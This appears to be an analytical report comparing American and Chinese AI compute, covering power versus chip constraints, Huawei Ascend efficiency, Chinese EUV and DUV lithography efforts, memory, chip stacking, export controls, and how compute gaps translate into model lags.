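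Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, takes the opposing view, that plentiful electricity can make up for scarce chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes him asking on a podcast why China can't combine four or ten times as many chips "because energy's free". ChinaTalk disagrees but acknowledges that the argument persuades people. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports Elon Musk's prediction that China will eventually "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of its electricity. It also reports that China plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity from 2026 to 2030. That averages 300 GW a year, less than China added in 2025 but more than five times what the United States added.

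### Compute per megawatt

Dividing a site's compute by its IT power shows how much electricity its chips need for a given amount of arithmetic.

| Site | Main chips | Compute (H100e) | IT power (MW) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Abilene | Nvidia | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,237 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,184 |
| Amazon and Anthropic, New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 818,000 | 1,037 | 789 |
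| VNET, Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 221 | 557 |
| Huawei, Horinger | Ascend 910C | 81,000 | 170 | 476 |
| Horinger, building due in 2028 | Ascend 950DT | 37,000 | 135 | 274 |

The American figures come from Epoch AI's current directory, which lists Colossus 2 as about a third larger than it was in August. The Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 do 2.5 times as much arithmetic per megawatt as the Ascend chips at Horinger.

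Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) found the same ratio by comparing hardware in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Huawei's 384-chip system draws 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 rack per unit of 16-bit arithmetic, 1.9 times as much per unit of memory bandwidth, and 1.2 times as much per unit of memory capacity. The bandwidth ratio is about the same at the two sites. A 910C has 3.2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and a Blackwell chip has 8, which gives Horinger about 2,000 terabytes a second per megawatt and Colossus 2 about 3,800.

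Much of the apparent decline from Huawei's 910C to its newer 950DT comes from how analysts rate the chips. The 910C doesn't natively support FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format used to rate the other chips, so Epoch AI rates it by comparing its 16-bit speed with the H100's. For a developer who needs FP8, the 910C is worth half that rating, which gives Horinger only about 240 H100e per megawatt. By that measure, the 950DT is a slight improvement.

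American sites are getting more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten, which implies that compute per megawatt at the largest sites is growing by about 40 percent a year. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. That figure probably applies to particular workloads, because Rubin's peak 8-bit speed is only 3.5 times that of the B300.

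### The power and chips needed to match Nvidia

The next table applies the two Horinger densities to the 2026 production estimates of 880,000 H100e for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia.

| | At 476 H100e per MW (910C) | At 274 H100e per MW (950DT) |
|---|---|---|
| IT power for Huawei's 2026 output | 1.8 GW | 3.2 GW |
| IT power for as much compute as Nvidia's 2026 output | 48 GW | 84 GW |
| Huawei chips for as much compute as Nvidia's 2026 output | 30 million | about 45 million |

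Running all the chips Huawei makes in the year therefore takes only 2 or 3 GW. In 2025, China added that much average electricity output every week or two.

Matching Nvidia would take far more power, but China could probably supply it. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent to IT power, according to Epoch AI, and data centres draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. On those assumptions, 48 GW of IT power would use between 300 and 510 TWh a year, or 3 to 5 percent of China's electricity use in 2025. That is close to the 479 TWh that Wood Mackenzie expects all Chinese data centres to use in 2030. China could generate this electricity by running its existing coal plants more. Goldman Sachs expects the country to have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, according to Fortune (2026).

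The 48 GW figure is rough. Even if the site's power estimate were exact, the uncertainty in Horinger's compute would put the requirement anywhere from 28 to 109 GW. This uncertainty doesn't affect the number of chips needed, which depends on the speed of each chip. China would need 20 times as many 910Cs as Huawei's total annual output of AI chips.

China would also need enough data centres to use 48 GW, the equivalent of more than 280 Horingers at its current size. *Leaders are hoping it will make up for its weakness in chips* cites a forecast by Ken Liu of the bank UBS that China will build another 25 GW of AI data centres by 2029, after building 5 GW in the past two years. At the 1.5 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip implied by the Horinger figures, 25 GW would hold 14 to 17 million Ascends, about ten years of production at Huawei's 2026 rate. Liu says the forecast depends on China making many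 more advanced chips.

The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) describes the two countries as having opposite shortages. A Chinese company could in principle build a 100 MW training campus in Ulanqab within a year, but couldn't fill it with AI chips.

### What cheap electricity saves

At full load, Horinger's 170 MW of IT equipment uses about 1.5 TWh of electricity a year. The table compares the cost of that electricity at different prices with the site's estimated capital cost of $6.4 billion.

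| Price per kilowatt-hour | Where it might apply | Annual bill | Share of capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | Chinese data centres, according to China Daily (2026) | $45 million | 0.7% |
| 5 cents | Cheapest western provinces, according to Fortune | $74 million | 1.2% |
| 8 cents | A large American user | $119 million | 1.9% |
| 25 cents | Beijing or Shanghai, according to Fortune | $372 million | 5.8% |

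Paying 3 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 8 saves $74 million a year, or about 1 percent of the capital cost. The calculation leaves out cooling but assumes the computers always run at full power, and these simplifications roughly cancel out. The lowest prices aren't available everywhere. Wood Mackenzie finds that Chinese data-centre development is still concentrated around coastal cities, and The Daily Star cites a Bank of America estimate that Chinese industrial power is on average only 30 percent cheaper than American power.

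Epoch AI's estimate of the capital cost may be too high, since it seems to be calculated from the site's power. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts Chinese construction costs at $5.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt. If the 910Cs cost $21,000 each, including networking, as in Huawei's CloudMatrix system, the site would cost about $3.4 billion. The annual saving on electricity would then be about 2 percent of that cost.

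The inefficiency of Huawei's chips cancels out most of this saving. One H100e uses about 18,400 kilowatt-hours a year at Horinger and 7,400 at Colossus 2. That electricity costs about $550 a year in China at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour and $590 in the United States at 8 cents. At 5 cents, the Chinese operator would pay $920. Electricity for the 910C is therefore cheaper per unit of compute only if the Chinese price is below about 3.2 cents.

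*How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares the cost of building a 400 MW site in each country and running it for three years. Nearly all the difference comes from construction, which is cheaper in China, and hardware, which gives the United States the overall advantage. The article slightly understates the importance of electricity by treating its cost as negligible, since 5 cents per kilowatt-hour adds up to about $530 million over three years, or 3 to 4 percent of the site's cost.

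American companies have little reason to slow down because of electricity prices. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimates that renting a gigawatt of AI compute costs roughly $10 billion a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt-year of electricity costs $700 million, or 7 percent of the rental cost.

These numbers support part of Aschenbrenner's argument. If electricity is a small part of the total cost, a chip that needs two and a half times as much can still be worth running. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* makes this point about Huawei's systems, suggesting their full cost might not be very different from that of American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* also predicts that Chinese users will cope with the power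 bills.

### What plentiful power does buy

The amount of power available matters more than its price. If an American developer is limited to a 200 MW grid connection for years, inefficient chips reduce the site's total compute. A Chinese developer who can get 500 MW can match that site's compute with Ascend chips that need two and a half times as much power for the same work, provided that Huawei can deliver the chips.

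Plentiful power also gives Huawei's engineers more design options. Patel, Nishball and Xie argue that a company without a power constraint can sensibly give up energy efficiency to connect more chips with optical links, which draw more electricity than copper. Huawei's 384-chip system depends on this trade-off.

Plentiful electricity can also help China keep old chips, including imported Nvidia ones, in use for longer. Dylan Patel reports that some AI companies have signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour. At one kilowatt per chip, electricity costs 8 cents an hour in the United States and 3 cents in China, so its price is no reason to retire an H100 in either country while compute is scarce. But an American operator who has run out of power may have to remove old chips to make room for Rubins, while a Chinese operator with spare power can run both.

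China's largest sites show little sign of the third expected benefit, faster construction. The first AI building at Horinger was running by June 2025, 20 months after workers began clearing the land. Epoch AI finds that Horinger's buildings take about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation. The largest AI data centres worldwide, most of them American, go from empty land to operation in less than two years. The Carnegie Endowment found in June 2026 that American projects move faster than those in most other countries, but warned that grid limits, permits and local opposition were making their lead fragile.

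Chinese companies might be able to build data centres faster if they had more chips. One building at Horinger was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but wasn't running until May 2026. Satellite images can't show whether the owner was waiting for chips, cooling equipment or customers. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* attributes China's many idle data centres to speculative building and competition between local governments.

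### When electricity would become decisive

Musk told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that companies might soon, perhaps that year, make "more chips than we can turn on", except in China (Energy Connects, *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI*). If he is right, China's power advantage will matter much more, but China will still need its own chips.

The table tests this with estimates for 2026. American designers produce 34 million H100e, three-quarters of which go to American companies, and Chinese designers produce 1.1 million. The high Chinese case counts only Huawei's chips and assumes that memory is unlimited, that SMIC uses all of its 60,000 advanced wafers a month for the Ascend 950, and that 66 percent of the dies work.

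| Scenario | New Chinese compute (million H100e) | New American compute in use (million H100e) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimates, all chips have power | 1.1 | 25.5 | United States ahead 23 times |
| Half of the new American chips lack power | 1.1 | 12.8 | United States ahead 12 times |
| High Chinese production, all chips have power | 13.8 | 25.5 | United States ahead 1.8 times |
| High Chinese production, half of the new American chips lack power | 13.8 | 12.8 | China ahead 1.1 times |

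Only the last scenario puts China ahead. Its 13.8 million H100e would need about 50 GW of IT power at the density planned for the 950DT, which China could supply. At current Chinese production, China would draw level only if the United States could power less than 1 GW of new AI data centres in a year. Dylan Patel expected the United States to add about 20 GW in 2026.

American exports could produce a similar result sooner. The Institute for Progress estimated that if Chinese companies had bought B30As equal to 45 percent of Nvidia's planned 2026 production, the United States would have acquired only 1.7 to 2.4 times as much new compute as China. A power shortage that idled half of the new American chips would have cut that ratio to between 0.85 and 1.2, leaving the two countries roughly level. China would also have avoided most of the efficiency penalty, because it would have been running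 Nvidia's chips.

If Chinese chips became plentiful, their inefficiency would matter more. Nvidia's output is likely to approach 100 million H100e in 2028. At Horinger's density, running enough chips to match that one year's output would take 210 GW of IT power, more than four times as much as matching Nvidia's 2026 output. Huawei's later chips should be more efficient, but China's spare power would no longer look unlimited.

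### How reviewers have graded Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner predicted that power would limit the largest clusters before chips did. Dubach (2026) judges in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that events in the United States have supported this prediction. Dubach's evidence includes waits of up to six years for large gas turbines, manufacturers whose order books were full through 2027, and Meta's order for ten gas plants to supply one planned data centre in Louisiana. The size of the largest site also fits Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected a cluster of about 1 million H100e and 1 GW in 2026, and Colossus 2 now has 1.5 million H100e and 1.2 GW of IT power.

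Dubach's evidence shows that power became scarce, but chips did too. In March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) wrote in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that the buildout was now limited mainly by the supply of processors and memory, after earlier limits from packaging and data-centre power. They estimated that AI would take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Aschenbrenner had based his forecast partly on AI's small share of TSMC's advanced production in 2024. TSMC needs new factory space before it can add many more machines, and Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall short of demand for two years.

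Aschenbrenner's forecast correctly identified power as a serious obstacle in the United States and predicted the turn to natural gas, but chips were the tighter limit by early 2026. A harder test will come in 2028, when he expected a 10 GW cluster.

Reviewers disagree more about China. *How did Leopold do? (2026)*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum for which the AI model Claude did most of the analysis, lists 7 nm chips and power infrastructure among the details Aschenbrenner got right. One commenter objected that China had yet to make a capable AI chip and was years behind Aschenbrenner's schedule. Another saw little sign of a state push for the largest possible models, and noted that Beijing was trying to help Huawei by discouraging imports of the H200.

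The first objection is overstated, because DeepSeek now serves its users on Huawei's chips. But the review's favourable grade covers only whether China can make 7 nm chips, while the argument that China could outbuild the United States depends on how many it can make. Patel, Nishball and Xie concluded in April 2025 that China was short of chips rather than power, and the 2026 production estimates also suggest this. The forecast that power would become a constraint before chips did has so far been wrong for China, though Aschenbrenner had said it was an open question how many chips SMIC could make.

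## Could China catch up in chipmaking after 2030?

China could catch up in chipmaking during the 2030s, but probably not by 2030. It would need its own EUV machines, far more high-bandwidth memory, or a way to get much more performance out of its existing 7 nm technology. Memory production is growing fastest. China's EUV prototype makes light but has not made a chip, and Huawei does not plan to use stacked layers of logic in its AI chips until 2030.

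### What an EUV machine has to do

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm for SMIC's DUV machines, so one exposure can print a pattern that SMIC needs several exposures to print. EUV light is hard to make. The Dutch company ASML makes all the EUV machines in commercial use. Its machines shoot droplets of molten tin through a vacuum at 70 metres a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Each machine repeats this 50,000 times a second.

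Air and glass absorb EUV light, so ZEISS, the German company that makes ASML's optics, uses mirrors instead of lenses and puts the whole system in a vacuum. The system weighs about 3.5 tonnes and has more than 35,000 parts. Even the best EUV mirrors each absorb about 30 percent of the light that reaches them, so less than 3 percent is left after ten mirrors, and a weak light source slows the machine down. Tiny errors in a mirror's shape also blur the pattern. The machine must also align each layer of the chip with the one below to within a few nanometres on every wafer.

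### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. According to StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*, which summarises the report, former ASML engineers reverse-engineered the machine and finished it in early 2025. It generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. Parts came from older ASML machines on the second-hand market, and Huawei coordinates the companies and research institutes involved.

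The Chinese government wants its prototype EUV machine to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. Neither date refers to volume production. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) called the machine capable of producing powerful AI chips. That claim goes beyond the evidence, because Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) says the machine had not exposed a wafer. The optics are a major obstacle because China has struggled to match the precision of Western suppliers, as Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* explains.

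ASML's history shows how long it can take to turn a prototype into a factory tool. Its first EUV prototype, in 2006, took 23 hours to produce one wafer, according to the Wikipedia article *Extreme ultraviolet lithography*. ASML deployed the technology by 2018, and by 2022 a machine could produce up to 200 wafers an hour. The company spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*.

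China should be faster in some respects, because its engineers know which design works and have parts to copy. But ASML had ZEISS to make its mirrors and bought Cymer, a light-source specialist, while China has to recreate the work of both. If China took the same 12 years as ASML to get from prototype to deployment, it would have factory-ready machines in 2037, or in 2031 if it took half as long.

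### Newer evidence on Chinese light sources

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026) reported in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the company claimed 90 percent Chinese content and was three to five years from mass production. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, according to Tom's Hardware, while ASML's production machines have about 600. Both Chinese results are also well below 250 watts, which IEEE Spectrum's *EUV lithography is brightening up* describes as ASML's long-standing target for volume production.

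ASML aims to raise the power of its EUV light source to 1,000 watts by 2030, which would increase output by about 50 percent, to 330 wafers an hour, according to Heise's *EUV Lithography*. Those figures imply that each wafer now spends about 14 seconds under the light and needs about three seconds for everything else. An otherwise identical machine would expose about 43 wafers an hour with a 100-watt source and about seven with a 15-watt source.

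A second Chinese approach replaces ASML's gas laser with a solid-state one. It turns 3.42 percent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, below the roughly 5.5 percent that Tom's Hardware says commercial use requires. Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, leads the team developing it.

Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points out that state-backed projects need to show results and attract funding. These motives are a good reason to discount publicity about individual components, but they apply less to the Shenzhen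 machine, which China kept secret.

### Chinese DUV machines could matter sooner

China can make more 7 nm chips without EUV, but it needs more immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. In July 2026 Reuters identified a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, as the maker of China's first production models. Aishengna plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The Reuters report, published in The Standard as *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), also described the EUV prototype as still years from production.

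ASML supplies about 130 immersion lithography machines in a typical year, but even 20 would be useful to China if they worked well. If each could expose 200 wafers an hour and ran 80 percent of the time, and a 7 nm wafer needed 40 immersion exposures, the 20 machines could process nearly 60,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to process about that many in 2026.

The first machines will probably do much less. Aishengna has not published their speed or how accurately they align layers, and SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT will use them for testing rather than volume production. The Financial Times compared an earlier prototype from one of Aishengna's teams to a machine ASML introduced in 2008. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical parts still come from Japan and that supplier delays limited output in 2026. Production wafers from one of these machines, with published speed and yield, would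 be better evidence of Chinese progress than another EUV announcement.

### What if China had plenty of memory?

Epoch AI tested an optimistic case in which Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030, compared with the 1.4 million some analysts expect. It assumes that 30 percent of those wafers go to HBM, compared with CXMT's 9 percent in 2026. That gives 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026.

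Huawei could then produce roughly 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, compared with the 1 million or so that Epoch AI expects from Chinese HBM in 2028. That would still be only 12 to 18 percent of the nearly 100 million H100e that Nvidia may produce in 2028, and Nvidia's output could grow further by 2030.

The remaining gap comes mostly from the chips. Epoch AI assumes Huawei makes only the Ascend 980 that year, with 384 GB of memory and 16 petaflops at 4-bit precision. Each chip would equal about four H100s at 8-bit precision, so Huawei would make 3 to 4.5 million Ascend 980s. They would hold roughly half as much HBM as Nvidia's 2028 output, if most of Nvidia's chips match Epoch AI's estimate for Rubin Ultra. But Rubin Ultra would do about 3.6 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as the Ascend 980, so the gap would be much smaller for work that depends on memory capacity.

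Epoch AI calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and small changes to its assumptions affect the result. With 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month instead of 2 million, Huawei's output would drop to between 8 and 13 million H100e. If each Ascend 980 needed only 192 GB, the same memory would be enough for twice as many chips, but Huawei would need twice as many logic dies.

Making enough logic dies could be a problem even in the original scenario. If the Ascend 980 does no more arithmetic per transistor than the 950, and SMIC's next process is 20 percent denser, each chip would need about 13 dies the size of those in the 950. If 66 percent of the dies worked and a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, Huawei would need about 40,000 to 65,000 wafers a month. If only 35 percent of the dies worked, it would need 80,000 to 120,000. SMIC could have that many wafers' worth of capacity by 2030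 if it meets its expansion targets, but would have to devote most of that capacity to Huawei's AI chips.

### How LogicFolding works

Huawei hopes to get around SMIC's limits on transistor density by stacking one layer of logic on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but two layers fit nearly twice as many into the same area. Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

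Stacking also shortens some of the wires, because a signal that would otherwise cross the chip can travel a short distance vertically to the other layer. This saves time and power. The connections have to be very dense, so Huawei needs hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on the two layers directly. The solder balls that connect the layers of HBM are too large and too far apart.

Huawei may later stack memory directly above or below the logic. In today's AI chips, data enters and leaves the logic die through its edges. Doubling a die's width and height quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge length for moving data. Stacking would avoid this mismatch by allowing connections across the whole face of the die.

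The results so far come from phone chips. Huawei's figures for its 2026 Kirin chip, reported by Epoch AI, are 54 percent higher density, 41 percent lower power and a 13 percent higher peak clock speed. Huawei measured the power saving at a lower clock speed and voltage, so the chip does not deliver the power and speed gains together. Huawei folded only the most critical parts of the chip.

### Why large AI chips are harder to stack

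A stack works only if both of its dies work. At the defect rate Epoch AI assumes for a Kirin phone chip, the chance that both work falls quickly as the dies get larger.

| Size of each die | One die works | Both dies in a stack work |
|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone chip) | 70% | 49% |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 35% | 12% |
| 800 mm² (near the maximum printable size) | 12% | about 1.5% |

These figures exclude bonding failures. Splitting a 400 mm² die into two 200 mm² layers leaves the same total area for defects, so stacking doesn't necessarily lower yield. But Huawei wants stacks with far more transistors than its current chips, which takes more silicon and so leaves more area for defects. A manufacturer can test dies first and bond only the good ones, but not if it bonds two whole wafers together, the method Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends on most.

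Stacking also makes chips harder to cool. It puts more heat into the same footprint, and the heat from one layer has to pass through the other to reach the cooler. This is a bigger problem for an Ascend, which uses hundreds of watts, than for a phone chip, which uses perhaps 10. Power also has to reach both layers, and large layers are more likely to warp or be misaligned when bonded. Adding a third layer makes all of these problems worse.

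Huawei is therefore using several generations of phone chips to improve the process, because they are small, run cool and sell in the tens of millions. The first Ascend with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030. Nvidia will probably stack logic in its Feynman generation in 2028, on a 1.6 nm process. Epoch AI estimates that Feynman will have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, while Huawei's target for its Kirin chips in 2031 is 400 million.

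LogicFolding also does little to increase the number of chips China can make. Two layers use twice as much silicon as one, so SMIC has to process more wafers to make the same number of chips. Stacking can make a chip faster and more efficient, but it can't make up for a shortage of wafers or memory.

### Tools China can still buy

China can still import most of the machines for bonding chips together. Epoch AI lists the main steps:

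| Step | Main suppliers | Do export controls apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vertical holes through the silicon | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | To Lam's tools, but not Tokyo Electron's |
| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | In limited cases |
| Bonding whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding tested dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
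| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

The open steps are enough for the two-layer chips Huawei is starting with. Epoch AI expects the controls to matter more when Huawei tries to raise yields and add layers. Chinese demand for bonding machines may already be growing. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Besi doesn't say how much of that was for logic chips, and Chinese memory makers also use hybrid bonding.

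Congress is considering much tighter controls on lithography. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC. It would also stop ASML from servicing the machines these companies already have. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk. In November the Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026).

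A ban on servicing could reduce China's output faster than a ban on sales, because SMIC's advanced production depends on ASML machines it has already installed. It would also affect memory production at CXMT. But Chinese factories are already preparing by hiring outside engineers and buying parts on the grey market, and a ban would give them a strong reason to accept Aishengna's machines before they are as good as ASML's.

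### Do export controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the export controls give Chinese suppliers a protected market. Before 2022, a Chinese chipmaker had little reason to risk its yield on an unproven local machine when it could buy an American or Japanese one. Once Washington could cut off foreign machines at any time, the local supplier became the safer choice, and each sale gave that supplier money and experience to develop its next model.

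The growth of China's toolmakers fits this argument. According to Tom's Hardware, the share of equipment that Chinese chip factories bought from domestic suppliers rose from about 10 percent to 35 percent in the three years to 2025, beating Beijing's target of 30 percent. Naura, China's largest toolmaker and now ranked fifth in the world, had revenue of 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 and 27.14 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

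Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing would have built this industry anyway. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the general controls. The fund's third phase has $47.5 billion, some of which is now going to lithography and chip-design software. Since the end of 2025, Beijing has required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. Beijing is also creating a protected market itself by turning away legal imports, as it did with Nvidia's H20.

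The EUV programme partly supports both sides. StratNews Global describes the prototype as the result of a six-year government effort, which would have begun around 2019, well before the October 2022 controls but a year after Washington started pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales to China. Huawei has tried to recruit ASML engineers since at least 2020, according to Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, and by then the United States had already restricted Huawei's access to chips. Beijing wanted its own EUV machines before the 2022 controls, but being cut off probably made the effort more urgent.

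Part of the disagreement comes from confusing self-sufficiency with output. A country can buy a larger share of its machines at home and still make fewer advanced chips than it would with foreign ones. By 2025, domestic machines had replaced more than 40 percent of China's etching and deposition tools but only 18 percent of its lithography tools, mostly those for older chips and packaging. In March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other Chinese chip companies called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". With foreign EUV machines, SMIC could have followed TSMC to 5 nm and 3 nm years ago.

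China still wanted a lot of foreign chipmaking machinery in 2024. It spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment that year, more than any other country, and accounted for 41 percent of ASML's system sales. That share fell to 33 percent in 2025 and 20 percent in 2026. Some of the earlier spending was stockpiling before new restrictions, and the machines China bought in those years will support its expansion for a long time. A weakness of imposing controls in stages is that each warning gives buyers time to stock up.

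The controls on machines have therefore probably both held down China's output of advanced chips this decade and helped its toolmakers grow. That growth could make the controls less effective in the 2030s. Congress may soon tighten the controls on chip sales as well. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders in both houses have agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, one of which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

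### Forecasts that China will overtake

Musk predicts that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, mainly because of electricity, but he also expects China to solve its chip problem. He argues that each new generation of leading chips brings smaller gains, which makes it easier for a follower to catch up. Dylan Patel thinks China's chances depend on how long AI takes to transform the economy, because a slower transformation would give China more time to build a complete chip industry of its own.

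Chinese solar panel and battery companies caught up this way, starting behind and then expanding until they dominated the world market. Memory may be following a similar course, since Huawei's supply of Chinese HBM should grow much faster than Nvidia's HBM supply through 2028. But gains at the leading edge are not yet small enough to help Huawei much. TSMC should keep roughly twice SMIC's transistor density through 2030, and stacking will widen Nvidia's lead for at least two years before Huawei can use stacking in its AI chips.

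By a rough calculation, Nvidia's output would pass 400 million H100e in 2030 if it kept growing after 2028 at the rate Epoch AI expects for 2026 to 2028. That would be 24 to 36 times Huawei's output in the optimistic memory scenario. If the gap then kept closing at its 2028 to 2030 rate, Huawei would match Nvidia between about 2034 and 2037. If Nvidia's output instead stopped growing in 2028 and Huawei's doubled every year after 2030, Huawei would catch up around 2033.

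Neither path is a forecast. On the first, Nvidia would be making more than 8 billion H100e a year by 2034, far more than the world could power, so American growth has to slow at some point. China's best chance of overtaking comes after that, provided it can keep expanding with its own machines. China may be able to keep building for longer if Nvidia's growth slows because of global shortages of memory, factory space or electricity for data centres, but if the cause is that customers no longer want so many chips, Huawei will face weaker demand too.

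## How much of a lead in AI does a compute advantage give, and for how long?

A tenfold compute advantage puts China about two and a half years behind the United States in hardware, yet its best models trail American ones by only about six to nine months. The gap in models is smaller probably mostly because new methods spread quickly between companies. How long the lead lasts depends largely on when AI systems start doing most AI research. If that happens before 2030, the United States will almost certainly still have far more chips, but by the mid-2030s China may have caught up.

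### From a ratio to a number of months

If American compute doubles every T months, the United States had half its present compute T months ago and a quarter of it 2T months ago. A country with R times less compute today is therefore where the United States was this many months ago:

lag = T × log₂(R)

A tenfold gap is about 3.3 doublings, so the lag is 23 months if compute doubles every seven months and 33 months if it doubles every ten.

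The best current value for T is about nine months. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or doubled about every nine months, down from roughly six times a year in 2023. Its January estimate, in *Data Insights*, was that total capacity doubled every seven months. The newer figure matches the longer record in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025.

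| American advantage | Lag at T = 7 | Lag at T = 9 | Lag at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 18 months | 23 months | 26 months |
| 8.1 times | 21 months | 27 months | 30 months |
| 10 times | 23 months | 30 months | 33 months |
| 18 times | 29 months | 38 months | 42 months |

The Institute for Progress's central estimate of the ratio between the top five developers in each country is 10, with a range of 6 to 18. Its ratio for all users is 8.1.

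Huawei's Horinger site offers a check on the formula. In August 2026, Colossus 2 had nearly 14 times as much compute as Horinger, which implies a lag of 26 months at the seven-month doubling time for the largest sites. Epoch AI's records show an actual lag of 24 months.

The formula is backward-looking, but the time China needs to reach today's American level depends on China's own growth. If its compute doubled every year, a tenfold increase would take 40 months.

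### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI adapted a method from exam design that uses results from many tests to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. On its rating scale, every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

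The measured gap between models depends heavily on the choice of tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent and V4 Pro scored 97. On a non-public test that asks models to rewrite software tools in another programming language, they scored 78 and 44. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. A small difference in scores can therefore hide a long lag, so the 2.7 percent gap between top models that Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford's AI Index calls for caution.

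Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's capabilities index in that time was American.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 led some analysts to say in July 2026 that the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that K3 outranked Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, while costing 40 percent less. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as writing that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six- to eight-month lag.

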